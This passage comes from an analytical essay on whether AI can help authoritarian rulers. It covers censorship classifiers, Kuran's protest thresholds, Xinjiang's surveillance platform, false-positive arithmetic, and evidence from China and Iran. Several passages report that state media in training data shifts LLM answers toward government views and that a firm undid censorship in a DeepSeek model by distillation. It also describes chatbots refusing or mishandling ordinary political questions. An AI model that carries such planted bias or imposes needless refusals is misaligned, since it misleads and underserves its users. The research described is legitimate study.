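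The experiment tested how well AI censors posts, not how well it measures opinion. A censor must judge each post correctly within minutes, while a pollster can wait and only needs an accurate total. Random mistakes would therefore matter less to a pollster. But the AI's mistakes were systematic because it failed to recognise the criticism that people had been most afraid to make. These errors would make the ruler look more popular than he was.

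A sudden burst of frankness during a crisis would be a disaster for a censor but would give a pollster the best data in years, provided somebody read it. Human reviewers who looked at the posts the software missed would quickly learn what it had overlooked. The ruler would then know how people felt, though perhaps too late to do much about it.

The self-censorship that deletion encourages may do more harm to the ruler's system than the deletion itself. A company that deletes a post can keep a copy and use it as an example of what to look for next time, but it has no copy of a post that someone decided not to write.

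### Would a large language model do better?

Large language models are already trained on much of the foreign data that Yang had to add. Their training text comes from around the world and includes Chinese-language writing from places without mainland censorship, so it probably includes demands for a Chinese leader's resignation even if nobody has made one on Weibo for years. A model can also use the surrounding conversation to work out what a new pun or nickname refers to. Law's claim that AI cannot censor ideas it has never read is probably too strong for current models.

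The protests against COVID restrictions in late 2022 were hard for older software to interpret. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, describes how demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper to signal dissent without writing anything forbidden. A classifier that searches for sensitive words would find none on the sheets. A current model given the photographs and news of the lockdowns could probably infer what the sheets meant.

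Margaret Roberts, who studies Chinese censorship, told Truex in 2026 that Yang's argument could still apply if a government used its own AI and the model was bad at politics. Chinese rules make this more likely. Since 2023, generative AI services have had to uphold "Socialist Core Values", and according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025), their training data must not include content that the authorities censor or consider illegal. Pan described using DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, to help relatives plan a visit to the Great Wall. When the conversation reached Mao Zedong, it disappeared, along with the ticket prices and opening times. Roberts said DeepSeek had refused to answer some questions about Chinese legal documents and had got others wrong.

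An official who asked such a chatbot to summarise complaints about Xi might get nothing useful, but he would not have to use the public version. Pan pointed out that some of the censorship happens in the application around the model, and a government could leave that part out. The censorship in the model itself may be removable too. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a July 2026 experiment by the AI company CTGT, which trained a new model on the answers of DeepSeek V4 Flash. The DeepSeek model refused politically sensitive questions or gave answers that flattered China, and CTGT expected the new model to inherit some of this. Its results suggest instead that developers can undo the censorship. If a private firm can do this, a state security ministry presumably can too.

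Large language models therefore weaken one half of Yang's argument, because they are better at recognising rare or disguised criticism. But they cannot detect criticism that nobody writes down, so the northern and southern provinces would still look the same.

Private messages might help, because people are usually franker with friends than in public, but only while they believe nobody else is reading. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* cites a study which found that after Hong Kong's national security law passed, Twitter users there deleted or restricted their accounts, removed old posts and moved away from political subjects. Removing old posts also erased evidence of what they had thought before they were afraid. Twitter is a foreign platform, so fear can also shrink the uncensored data that helped in Yang's experiment. Other research cited in the paper found that personal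 legal threats and the certainty of government surveillance made people censor themselves more than laws setting out what the government would tolerate did.

A ruler would learn most from private messages while people didn't know he was monitoring them. The monitoring is hard to keep secret if he acts on what he learns. Anyone who hears of an arrest over a private joke, or of a joke that was never delivered, may suspect that messages are being read.

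A dictator could look for differences in how careful people are in different settings. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 526 Weibo users about how they censored themselves on various topics when posting, reposting and commenting, and how they got around censorship. If people are freer in one of these settings than another, the gap would give a rough idea of how much they hold back. It would miss anything they hold back everywhere, and people who fear the censor may also be careful when answering a survey.

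### Inferring what people never say

Amodei suggests that AI might detect disagreement people don't express, which would avoid the problem of silence if it worked. The software could start with people whose real opinions are already known. It would look for other things they have in common, such as what they read, what they joke about and when they go quiet, and then search for the same patterns in everyone else.

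Software that predicts opinions learns from examples of people whose opinions are known. Surveys can supply these in a free country, where most people have little reason to lie. In a frightened country, the people who openly oppose the ruler are unusually brave, and many who openly support him are pretending. Software trained on these examples would get good at predicting what people say in public, which the ruler could already see. It might even seem very accurate, because he would be checking its predictions against other public statements.

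This makes the task hard, but not impossible. A ruler might get better examples from secretly recorded conversations, or from exiles who can speak freely, although people who leave a country may differ from those who stay. He could also check the results for each district against a secret ballot. If the software predicted that one district was much angrier than another, and that district also spoiled more ballots, he would have some reason to trust it. A managed election would then also be useful to him as a test of his AI system.

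An official could also survey simulated residents instead of real ones, by asking a large language model to answer questions as if it were a thousand different people in a province and then counting the answers. No real respondent would have to fear the police when answering. But the model can only base its answers on what the official gives it and the text it was trained on, a lot of which the state may have written.

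*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Chinese state-coordinated media with a large, openly available training dataset. More than 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in the dataset shared substantial phrasing with the state material, according to Clark and Kiderra's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*. Matches made up about 1.64 percent of all the Chinese documents, but as much as 23 percent of those that mentioned Chinese political leaders or institutions. Only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest had spread elsewhere on the web, so a developer could not remove them just by excluding the government's own pages.

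The researchers then gave a small open model additional training on scripted state news. Its answers were more favourable to the government than the unmodified model's nearly 80 percent of the time. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, written by the same team, gives an example. Asked in Chinese whether China was an autocracy, the model said it was before the extra training and said China was a democratic country afterwards. The team warns that the experiment probably exaggerates the effect the same text would have in ordinary training, because recently added documents tend to have more influence.

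Commercial models showed a similar pattern. The researchers asked them the same political questions about China in Chinese and in English, and human raters judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3 percent of the time. On other subjects the language made no difference. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within that country, models also gave more favourable answers in the local language where the government had more control over the media. This is only a correlation. The team found the same pattern when it repeated the test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Messing, a member of the team, found that newer models completed phrases from state media substantially more often than older ones.

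Translation does not seem to explain this. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, asked models the same questions in the simplified characters used in mainland China and the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. Asked about the Uyghurs in simplified characters, ChatGPT described their music and festivals and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority. Asked in traditional characters, it described camps and accused the Chinese government of genocide. All the models tested showed some bias of this kind. Software that predates today's chatbots had it too. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia, with the same kind trained on Chinese Wikipedia, and found that the two associated censored concepts with very different adjectives.

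None of these studies asked a model to imitate Chinese citizens, but they suggest that a ruler who surveyed simulated citizens in his own language could get answers that repeat what his own newspapers print. The bias should matter less when a model summarises real messages, because the complaints are in the text it is given. Even then, the model might play them down. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board found American models sometimes behaved as though an authoritarian country's political restrictions applied to users elsewhere.

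### Kuran's ten people

Even a ruler who knows exactly how much people dislike him may not see a revolt coming. Kuran explains why with an example of ten people, each of whom has a threshold, which is the share of the population that must already be protesting before that person will join in. Someone who hates the ruler but is very frightened may have a high threshold, and so may someone who quite likes him.

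Suppose the ten thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent. The person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever anyone else does, so 10 percent of the population is protesting. Everyone else will join only if at least 20 percent are already protesting, so the revolt stops at one person.

If the second person's threshold drops from 20 to 10, perhaps because the police have insulted him, he joins the first protester. Now 20 percent are protesting, which is enough for the third person to join. That makes 30 percent, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine people are protesting. The tenth stays at home because he will join only when all ten people, himself included, are already protesting.

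Let F(x) be the share of people whose threshold is x or lower. If a share x is protesting and F(x) is larger than x, more people will join, and the protest stops growing once F(x) equals x. In the first case, F(10%) is 10 percent, so the protest stops growing at 10 percent. In the second, F(10%) is 20 percent, so the protest keeps growing until it reaches 90 percent.

The average threshold barely changes between these two cases, and it can be a very poor guide to what will happen. The last row of the table below is an additional example, not one of Kuran's.

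| Thresholds of the ten people (percent) | Average | Final number of protesters |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| 0, then 20 for each of the other nine | 18 | 1 |

In the last row nearly everyone is on the verge of revolt, yet the country is as quiet as in the first. A survey that measured the average to within two points would be excellent by ordinary standards, but it could not distinguish the first row from the second.

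A system that measured everyone separately would do better, since it could work out the whole pattern of thresholds. But a threshold is harder to measure than an opinion. It describes what somebody would do in a situation that may never have happened, and even that person may not know what they would do. It also changes with events, including what the government does. And people see how many are protesting on their own street or at their factory, not the national percentage, so the ruler would also need to know who sees whom.

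Knowing average opinion would still help a dictator decide whether to mobilise troops or offer a concession, but he can't expect to predict the date of an uprising from it.

The 2022 protests in China roughly fit this expectation. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that opposition to the lockdowns grew over months despite extensive online censorship and surveillance, and culminated in direct criticism of the central leadership. The government had time to learn that people were frustrated, but according to Pei, the protests still took it by surprise. We don't know what the leaders heard from their monitoring or whether they believed it, so the case doesn't show that the monitoring failed to pick up the anger.

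AI may be more useful to a ruler once a protest has begun, because he would no longer need to predict how people would behave. He would only need to notice quickly that they were joining and find out who might join next. In Kuran's second case, once two people are protesting, he could stop the revolt there by using a threat or a favour to raise the third person's threshold from 20 to 30.

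## Can AI pick out the people who threaten the ruler?

To keep a third person from joining two protesters, the police need to know who he is. AI can help a great deal if they are already looking for him, but identifying him is much harder if they have never heard of him.

### Known suspects and unknown opponents

If the police have a photograph of a woman who organised a strike, facial recognition software can compare it with the face of everyone who walks through a railway station, and an officer can settle a doubtful match by asking to see an identity card. China's police could follow a known person even without such software. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) describes how they did this with the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that the police ministry proposed in 1998. If a petitioner on a police blacklist booked a ticket to Beijing, the system notified the local police,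 who sent officers to stop the trip.

An opponent whom nobody has noticed is not on any blacklist and may not have done anything yet. Software can only look for traits that opponents are supposed to share, such as the people they call or the places they go. Plenty of harmless people have the same traits, and an identity card does not show what someone intends to do. In *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian describe the difference between finding known opponents and finding unnoticed ones as "not of degree but of kind".

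### From a petrol pump to a police visit

The authorities in Xinjiang, the region of north-western China where most of the country's Uyghurs live, have attempted the harder task on a large scale. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which collects records on everyone in the region and flags people for investigation. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, shows how it works. The organisation obtained a copy of the mobile app officials use to communicate with the platform and reverse-engineered it with help from Cure53, a Berlin security company. They had no password, so they saw the app's forms and code but no live data.

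The platform gets its records from cameras, checkpoints, petrol stations and electricity meters. Some checkpoints also collect identifying numbers from people's phones without their knowledge. Officials add more during home visits, including a person's height, blood type and political affiliation.

Something as ordinary as buying petrol can trigger a flag. Drivers in Xinjiang have to swipe their identity cards at the pump, where a camera reads the number plate. If a man fills up his brother's car, the driver's name does not match the owner's, and the platform sends an alert to an official's phone. The official has to investigate, choose a reason for the mismatch from a drop-down menu, and say whether the police should look into it further. Unusual electricity use leads to a similar visit, and the official can record that the household has been renovating or has bought new appliances, or that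 there is "no explanation".

People who fail these checks may end up on a list for possible detention. Others can no longer travel. One man, whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim, moved around freely for a week after the police released him from detention, then set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him that they updated the list every day and that he should stay away from public places.

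Much of this requires little AI. Human Rights Watch found that the platform seemed to rely largely on rules of the form "if a, then b". James Mulvenon, an intelligence contractor who examined leaked documents about the platform, described it more grandly as a "cybernetic brain" that substitutes artificial intelligence for human judgment. The central system could be more sophisticated than the app, but the rules that outsiders have seen are simple.

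Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) analyses a leaked list of more than 2,000 people from Xinjiang's Aksu prefecture. The platform had apparently flagged them, and officials then sent them to "political education" camps. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. Human Rights Watch called the number and reached her sister. Others were detained for repeatedly switching off their phones, and one man for having studied the Quran in the mid-1980s. The authorities cited terrorism or extremism for about 10 percent of the detentions, but they did not accuse even these people of committing or plotting violence. About four in five of them were listed because of something a relative had done.

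Officials acted on most of the flags. According to a June 2017 police bulletin obtained by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in about a week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to camps and formally arrested another 706, together two-thirds of the list. They put 2,096 under preventive surveillance and had not yet dealt with 5,508, according to The Irish Times' *China Cables*. Some people on the list turned out to be dead, and someone else was using their identity cards. The Chinese embassy in London called the leaked documents "pure fabrication", but specialists who examined them judged them authentic.

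The high detention rate doesn't mean that the platform was usually right, because the officials who were supposed to catch its mistakes first condemned people almost at random and later cleared nearly everyone. One official told Human Rights Watch that after his superiors set arrest quotas, he and his colleagues arrested drunkards, people who argued with their neighbours and people who were lazy, and accused them of being extremists. Later, exhausted by the number of checks, they asked leading questions such as "you were working the fields?" and recorded that all was well.

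### Ten threats in a million people

Any system that scores people for risk needs a threshold, a score above which the police act. Lowering the threshold means the police miss fewer opponents (false negatives) but catch more harmless people (false positives), and raising it does the reverse. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma.

The dilemma is worst when real threats are rare. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that is 99 percent accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are threats. Suppose this means it flags 99 percent of the threats and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. It will then catch about ten threats but also flag about 10,000 other people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat.

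The general formula for the share of flagged people who are threats is

b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the base rate, s is the share of threats that the system flags, and f is the share of harmless people that it flags. In this case b is only 0.00001. That is also why an overall accuracy figure can mislead a ruler who is thinking of buying such a system. Software that never flagged anyone would be right about 99.999 percent of these people.

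The base rate depends on whom the ruler counts as a threat. If he counts anyone who might join a demonstration, there could be 50,000 threats in the million. The same system would flag 49,500 of them and 9,500 harmless people, so 84 percent of the flags would be correct. But he could hardly arrest 59,000 people quietly, and he could not tell from the list which few were likely to start a demonstration.

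### Would better AI help?

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that better AI cannot solve this problem, and that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events. But the number of false alarms depends on the error rate, which better AI may be able to reduce. If the system wrongly flagged one harmless person in 100,000 instead of one in 100, it would flag ten harmless people along with the ten threats, and the police could easily investigate all twenty.

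The ruler could choose a different threshold even without a better system. The table below comes from an independent calculation. It assumes that the risk scores of harmless people and of threats form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give the 99 percent figures above.

| Threats caught, out of ten (average) | Harmless people flagged, out of a million |
|---|---|
| 9.99 | 59,000 |
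| 9.9 | 10,000 |
| 9 | 370 |
| 5 | 2 |

On these assumptions, a ruler willing to miss one threat in ten could avoid more than 96 percent of the false positives. Real scores are unlikely to be this accurate, because some harmless people look very much like opponents.

A second test could help more if it were just as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's. If the police used it on everyone on the list, it would clear 99 percent of the 10,000 harmless people and leave about 100. A third such test would leave about one, and on average 9.7 of the ten threats would still be on the list.

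The weak point is the assumption that the tests' mistakes are unrelated. A journalist who interviews dissidents may call the same numbers as a conspirator and visit the same flats. If one test uses her phone records and another uses her movements, both will probably flag her. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 harmless people are in her position. The second test would leave these 1,000 and about 90 others. The third would leave the same 1,000 and about one other, so further tests of this kind would remove almost no one.

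To clear the journalist, the police need different evidence, such as what she says to the dissidents. A large language model could read the messages of all 10,000 people far faster than human analysts could, and might show that she is asking for interviews. Running the same model on the same messages again would not be an independent check, since it would probably repeat its mistakes. The model would also be of little use against conspirators who put nothing revealing in writing.

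The police can also raise the base rate by searching only among people connected to someone they already suspect. Suppose the known dissidents in a city have a total of 10,000 friends and relatives, of whom 100 are threats. The original test would flag 99 of the threats and 99 harmless people, so half of the flags would be right instead of one in a thousand. The Xinjiang platform includes a category called "Four Associations" for people with links to criminal cases, fugitives, people abroad or people under special watch. The police can therefore find some unknown opponents by starting from known suspects, but they will still miss opponents who have no such links.

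Anastasopoulos and Lian give two other reasons to doubt that better AI will help, and these are harder to answer. Officials and software vendors may supply false or flattering data. People also learn what the system looks for and avoid it, for instance by leaving their phones at home. The Xinjiang platform flags phones that disappear from the network, but phones also disappear when people lose or break them. Software trained on past cases has few real conspirators to learn from, and the authoritarian data problem makes records of their conversations especially scarce. Some future opponents may not yet know that they will oppose the ruler, so they have no such intention for the software to detect.

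Better AI could therefore make the list of suspects much shorter, but a ruler who arrested everyone on it would probably still arrest many harmless people. A ruler may be satisfied with an imperfect police state, even though Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that a perfect one is "mathematically out of reach".

### How much does a ruler mind false positives?

There is a dilemma only if false positives hurt the ruler. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that they do, because false positives waste police time, create grievances and show people that obedience will not keep them safe.

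The authorities in Xinjiang seem to have cared little about false flags. Official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and the instructions ICIJ obtained called for detention in almost every case unless officials could rule out their suspicions. The Aksu list includes a man who was sent to a camp because suspicion of him "cannot be eliminated". Officials who follow such a rule can detain everyone the system flags without worrying about the 10,000 false flags in a million, and hope the ten real threats are among the detainees.

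Samantha Hoffman, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, told ICIJ that the apparent randomness is deliberate, because people are more afraid when they don't know what will get them into trouble. That fear may keep them from doing anything unusual, but randomness can also weaken their reason to obey, which depends on how much opposing the government raises their risk of detention. Under the 99 percent system, opposition would raise a person's risk from 1 percent to 99 percent. In some villages in southern Xinjiang, the police reportedly had orders to detain nearly 40 percent of adults. A villager there faced a risk of about 40 percent even if he did nothing, so opposition could add at most about 60 percentage points.

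A government with enough police can survive the resulting anger, as the harsh regime does in Gehlbach and colleagues' model. The Chinese government says Xinjiang had no terrorist incidents in the three years after it began its campaign. Even if true, this doesn't show the platform could recognise terrorists, because such a large sweep might have caught the few who existed along with many other people.

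The harm that mistakes do to the government also depends on whom the police wrongly flag and what happens to those people. Uyghurs are less than 1 percent of China's population, and most other Chinese people never saw the camps. False positives were more dangerous for the government when they could affect anyone, as when the COVID health codes on people's phones wrongly sent them into quarantine. Ten thousand warning messages would cause much less anger than ten thousand arrests, though they would also alert the ten real conspirators. Xu argues that governments have a reason to keep repression mild and hard to see, so that people do not start hiding their opinions.

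### More prisoners and less welfare

Police elsewhere in China detain far fewer people for political reasons than in Xinjiang, and Xu tested whether surveillance changed the number. He divides discontented people into radicals, who organise protests, and moderates, who may join them. A ruler who cannot tell them apart has to buy off the moderates with welfare and public services for everyone. Once he can identify the radicals, it is cheaper to arrest them. Better surveillance should therefore lead to more political prisoners and less welfare. Miller, by contrast, found that welfare spending tended to rise after autocrats did badly in elections. The two findings are compatible, because a ruler can learn from votes how many people are unhappy but not who they are.

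In the second phase of Golden Shield, China's police ministry installed networks of street cameras in about 50 counties by 2008, another 130 by 2010 and another 470 by 2012. Xu compared how each group changed after the cameras arrived with how counties without cameras changed over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, gives the effect of the cameras if counties with and without them would otherwise have changed in the same way.

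The data do not show the same staggered timing for the first phase, which built population databases and systems for tracking identity cards. Xu compared about 40 prefectures (the administrative level above counties) that had finished this phase by 2005 with about 280 that finished later.

| What changed, relative to places without the system | Phase | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Local spending on police, prosecutors and courts | First | 3.6 to 11.6 percent higher |
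| Local welfare spending | First | About 31 million yuan a year lower per county |
| Local education spending | First | No clear effect |
| Political prisoners | Cameras | About 0.1 more per county each year, against an average of 0.13 |
| Hospital beds | Cameras | 2.4 percent fewer |
| Pupils in primary and middle schools | Cameras | No clear effect |

The range for security spending comes from two statistical methods, which Xu treats as upper and lower bounds. A third method gave 6.9 percent. The central government paid for most of Golden Shield, so equipment costs alone do not explain the increase. Welfare spending still grew, but more slowly than in other counties.

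The effect on political prisoners is large as a percentage but small in absolute terms: one extra prisoner per county every ten years, or roughly 60 a year across all the counties that got cameras early. The effect was about the same size when Xu left out Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where the police arrest the most activists.

The evidence on the cameras is stronger than the evidence on the databases. Before 2012, the number of prisoners changed in almost the same way in the last group of counties to get cameras as in the comparison counties, and past arrests did not predict which counties would get cameras. For the databases, Xu counted a prefecture as having finished the first phase if the ministry had given its police an award for their work on the project. Police departments that win awards may also be good at getting bigger budgets, whatever equipment they have. The spending data also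 stop in 2007, only two years after the first phase ended.

Some of the results for public goods are hard to interpret. Counties with cameras also produced less grain, cotton and oil crops, which Xu takes as a sign that governments were investing less in agriculture. But the ministry put cameras mainly in towns, and farms near growing towns may have been losing land to housing anyway.

The prisoner figures come from a database that a United States congressional commission maintains, drawing partly on lists from human rights groups. The database leaves out anyone whose arrest nobody reported. By 2017 the camera counties were no longer arresting more people than the others. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest, or that dissidents may have learned to hide.

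Even if the cameras did cause the extra arrests, it isn't clear that they identified anyone the police didn't already know about. Golden Shield included a database of people whom the police already considered dangerous, and cameras make such people easier to follow. Most of the political prisoners were in custody for acts such as speech, association and spreading information, which activists often do in the open. The study is good evidence that surveillance helps a government arrest opponents, but weaker evidence that it helps identify them.

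### Facial recognition and local protest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) examined in *AI-tocracy* whether facial recognition reduces unrest. They collected 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from the news. They matched these with contracts under which local police and other security agencies bought facial recognition systems. In one contract, a police department in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

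After unrest in a prefecture, its security agencies bought more facial recognition technology the next quarter. A one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) increase in unrest was associated with a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. Those that had acquired more facial recognition later hired fewer police officers and put a larger share of recruits in skilled desk jobs.

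It is harder to find out whether the purchases worked, because the police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using storms and rain, which the police can't control and which affect whether people protest on a day when there is unrest elsewhere in the country. The same kind of weather had a smaller effect on unrest in prefectures that had already bought a lot of facial recognition for security purposes. Systems bought by hospitals, banks and schools made no such difference, so the result probably isn't due to those prefectures being richer or more modern.

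Unlike the weather, purchases of facial recognition are not random. A prefecture that buys a lot of it may also train its police better or settle disputes faster, and the study could mistake the effects of those practices for effects of the software. The study's data also miss many protests. Göbel's collection covers only three years but has about eight times as many protests as the events Beraja and colleagues found in seven. If well-equipped police were also better at keeping protests out of the news, unrest would seem to fall even if it did not. Beraja and colleagues reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that their counts are similar to those from Radio Free Asia. They also say that they do not attribute China's political stability mainly to AI.

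If the effect is real, the cameras could have produced it without finding any secret opponents. Police who can use facial recognition to identify everyone at a demonstration can arrest its leaders the next day, and people who know this may stay at home.

### China in November 2022 and Iran in January 2026

Surveillance did not prevent large protests in either country. The governments may not have known the protests were coming, or people may have protested even though they expected to be watched.

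The Chinese government mainly failed to deter the protests of November 2022. It had an open warning in October, when banners attacking the "dictator" and the surveillance state appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. It could learn about much of the frustration with the lockdowns from ordinary complaints. The demonstrators' blank sheets of paper show that they expected the authorities to be watching. Fear of punishment changed how they protested but did not keep them at home.

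If Pei is right that the protests took Beijing by surprise, the leaders also did not know when or where the unrest would start, though this was a smaller failure. Many of the people who joined had probably never done anything to attract police attention, so software for tracking known dissidents would not have helped much.

After the protests, the authorities found some of the participants, and Anastasopoulos and Lian report that the government detained or pressured them. On 7 December the government also relaxed its COVID restrictions for everyone. On Xu's argument, we would expect arrests instead of concessions, but the government used both. The protests may not have been the only reason for the concession, because the restrictions were also straining the economy.

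In Iran, surveillance failed much more clearly to deter people. After the 2022 protests over the treatment of women, the government installed street cameras with AI to detect women who broke the rules on covering their hair. Many women kept breaking the rules in public. New protests over soaring prices and a collapsing currency began in late December 2025, according to Ynet's *Iran’s crackdown continues*. By January they had reached all 31 provinces, and Anastasopoulos and Lian describe them as the largest since 1979, with millions of people in the streets. Iran International reported that demonstrators in the city of Tabriz disabled surveillance cameras.

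The government did not need AI to discover that people were angry about prices. It may have underestimated how many would come out, but there is no good public evidence of what its leaders expected. The cameras clearly failed to frighten people into staying at home.

The government stopped the protests by killing people. Amnesty International's *What happened at the protests in Iran?* (2026) describes massacres, mainly on 8 and 9 January, during the deadliest period of repression in decades of its research. The death toll is still uncertain. Iran Human Rights' *New Evidence of Systematic Killings and Violent Suppression* reports 3,428 protester deaths verified by the group. The UK government's *IRN Country Bulletin Protests of December 2025 to January 2026* cites a human rights news agency that had confirmed 6,221 deaths by 28 January and was investigating another 17,091. Anastasopoulos and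 Lian say the total may have exceeded 30,000.

Gulf News' *Drones, automation and speed* reports that the Iranian authorities also cut off almost all internet access. A shutdown makes it harder for protesters to find one another, but it also deprives the government of the messages its software would analyze. The government evidently cared more at that point about stopping people from communicating with one another than about collecting information on them.

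*AI-tocracy* is about much smaller events than these two, so they do not contradict it. Suppose the police in a city can detain 1,000 people. If 2,000 demonstrate, each faces a 50 percent risk of arrest, but if 100,000 demonstrate, the risk is 1 percent. Facial recognition might allow the police to name all 100,000, but they could still detain only 1,000. Cameras may therefore keep many small protests from growing but do little to stop one that is already large. Nobody can count the uprisings that surveillance prevented, so the two it did not prevent are a poor guide to how often it works.

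Surveillance was more useful to the Iranian government afterwards. Ynet reports that the authorities used street cameras, shop cameras and drone video to trace demonstrators to their homes and workplaces. Gulf News describes a police video in which drones hover outside apartment windows to find people who were chanting slogans indoors. The news agency that the UK government cites had recorded 42,324 arrests by 28 January. If two million people took part, a figure chosen only for illustration, about one in fifty had been arrested. The others may not be safe. The Lowy Institute's *Technology of repression* explains that Iran's network monitoring can be combined with physical surveillance to make arrests long after a protest ends. Most of these people were unknown opponents in December, but anyone whose face a camera recorded in January is now a known suspect, and this technology is best at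 finding known suspects.

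## Does automated reporting stop officials from lying upward?

A ruler can use street cameras to identify people who joined a demonstration, but not to learn whether the harvest came in or how well a factory is run. To find out, he has usually had to ask the officials who would be blamed if the news was bad. Sensors and databases let him bypass those officials for some facts, but officials often still control the equipment or the reports based on its data.

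### How small exaggerations add up

Suppose farmers harvest 100 tonnes of grain. The township, county, prefecture and province each add 10 percent to the figure before passing it on, so the figure that reaches the capital is 146 tonnes, although no official has exaggerated by much. If the state takes 30 percent of the reported harvest, it takes 44 tonnes instead of 30 and leaves the farmers 56 instead of 70.

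The capital could correct for this if it knew that every level added exactly 10 percent. But if each level adds between 0 and 20 percent, a report of 146 tonnes could mean a true harvest of anywhere from 71 to 146 tonnes. Discounting every report by the same percentage would also penalise honest provinces. A province that truthfully reported 100 tonnes would get credit for only 68, and its officials would soon learn to exaggerate like the others.

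The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign from 1958 to 1962 to rapidly industrialise a mostly agrarian China, ended in a famine that killed millions. A 2011 study by James Kung and Shuo Chen, cited in *Concealing Corruption* (Pan and Chen, 2018), found that provincial leaders with stronger career incentives were more likely to falsify figures for the grain the state collected, and that this led to more deaths.

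Lying was not the only cause of the famine. In their survey of authoritarian institutions, Egorov and Sonin blame gross mismanagement and the dictator's disregard for human life. They suggest that some of the mismanagement came from valuing loyalty over competence.

### Why a ruler may prefer a mediocre adviser

A ruler could appoint competent advisers to catch such lies, but he may not want to. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a formal model to explain why.

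In the model, the ruler is sometimes in danger but cannot tell when. He can take expensive precautions or carry on as usual, and he loses power only if he carries on as usual while in danger. His adviser judges the danger correctly with probability θ, which measures competence, but may lie about what he sees. If the adviser sees danger and says all is well, the ruler will probably fall, and the opposition will then reward the adviser. But if the adviser has misread the situation, the ruler survives, discovers the lie and punishes him.

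An adviser who sees danger therefore lies only if the opposition's reward is greater than

w + (w + π) × (1 − q)(1 − θ) / (qθ),

where w is his pay for staying loyal, π is the punishment and q is the probability that the ruler is in danger. The last fraction shrinks as θ grows. A competent adviser is surer that the ruler will fall, so he has less fear of punishment and will settle for a smaller reward.

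The table uses invented numbers to illustrate what this means for the ruler. He is in danger a fifth of the time, the adviser's pay is 1, the punishment is 3 and precautions cost 10. The opposition's offers follow an exponential distribution with an average of 2, so small offers are more common than large ones.

| | Adviser who is right 90% of the time | Adviser who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
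| Smallest reward that tempts him to lie | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| How often the ruler loses power | 6.5% | 5.3% |
| How often the ruler takes precautions | 20% | 29% |
| Ruler's expected loss if a fall costs him 60 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Ruler's expected loss if a fall costs him 100 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

A ruler who expects a quiet retirement if he falls loses only 60, so he does better with the competent adviser. If he expects his successor to execute him, the loss rises to 100 and the mediocre adviser becomes the better choice.

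A ruler who executes his rivals faces fewer challengers for a while, but whoever eventually defeats him cannot risk letting him return. He therefore expects to be executed if he is defeated, and starts choosing advisers for loyalty. In Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel* (2023), Egorov adds that the resulting bad advice creates problems that make the ruler more paranoid and repressive. Rulers can avoid this cycle if they expect one another to be merciful. In nineteenth-century Mexico, for example, 17 of the 54 leaders held the post more than once.

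Egorov and Sonin apply the argument to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Putin had come to rely on old personal connections instead of professional bureaucrats, and had given high office to as many as seven former bodyguards. Before the invasion, he ignored military and foreign policy experts unless they fully supported the war.

The model fits this case less well than it seems to. In the table, a ruler with the mediocre adviser makes mistakes 20 percent of the time instead of 12.5, but most of them are needless precautions. The fatal mistake becomes rarer, which is why a frightened ruler wants this adviser. Egorov and Sonin write that choosing loyalty ultimately makes a fatal mistake more likely, but that doesn't follow from the ruler's choice in the model. Because an invasion is not a needless precaution, they also have to add that an adviser chosen for loyalty gives poor advice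 even when he has no opportunity for betrayal. That is plausible, but their evidence about Putin's circle is, as they acknowledge, largely anecdotal.

The evidence that rulers trade competence for loyalty is firmer. Egorov and Sonin cite a study of 12,000 appointments in China's army, which found that the leadership favoured loyal officers over those with combat experience when its worries shifted from foreign to domestic threats. They also cite work suggesting that the Chinese Communist Party after Mao avoided the problem by rotating officials between jobs.

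If Putin did dismiss experts who warned him, accurate information reached him and he didn't use it. Automated reporting cannot fix that, though it could help a ruler who wants the truth but depends on officials far below him to send it.

### Complaints that stopped at the prefecture

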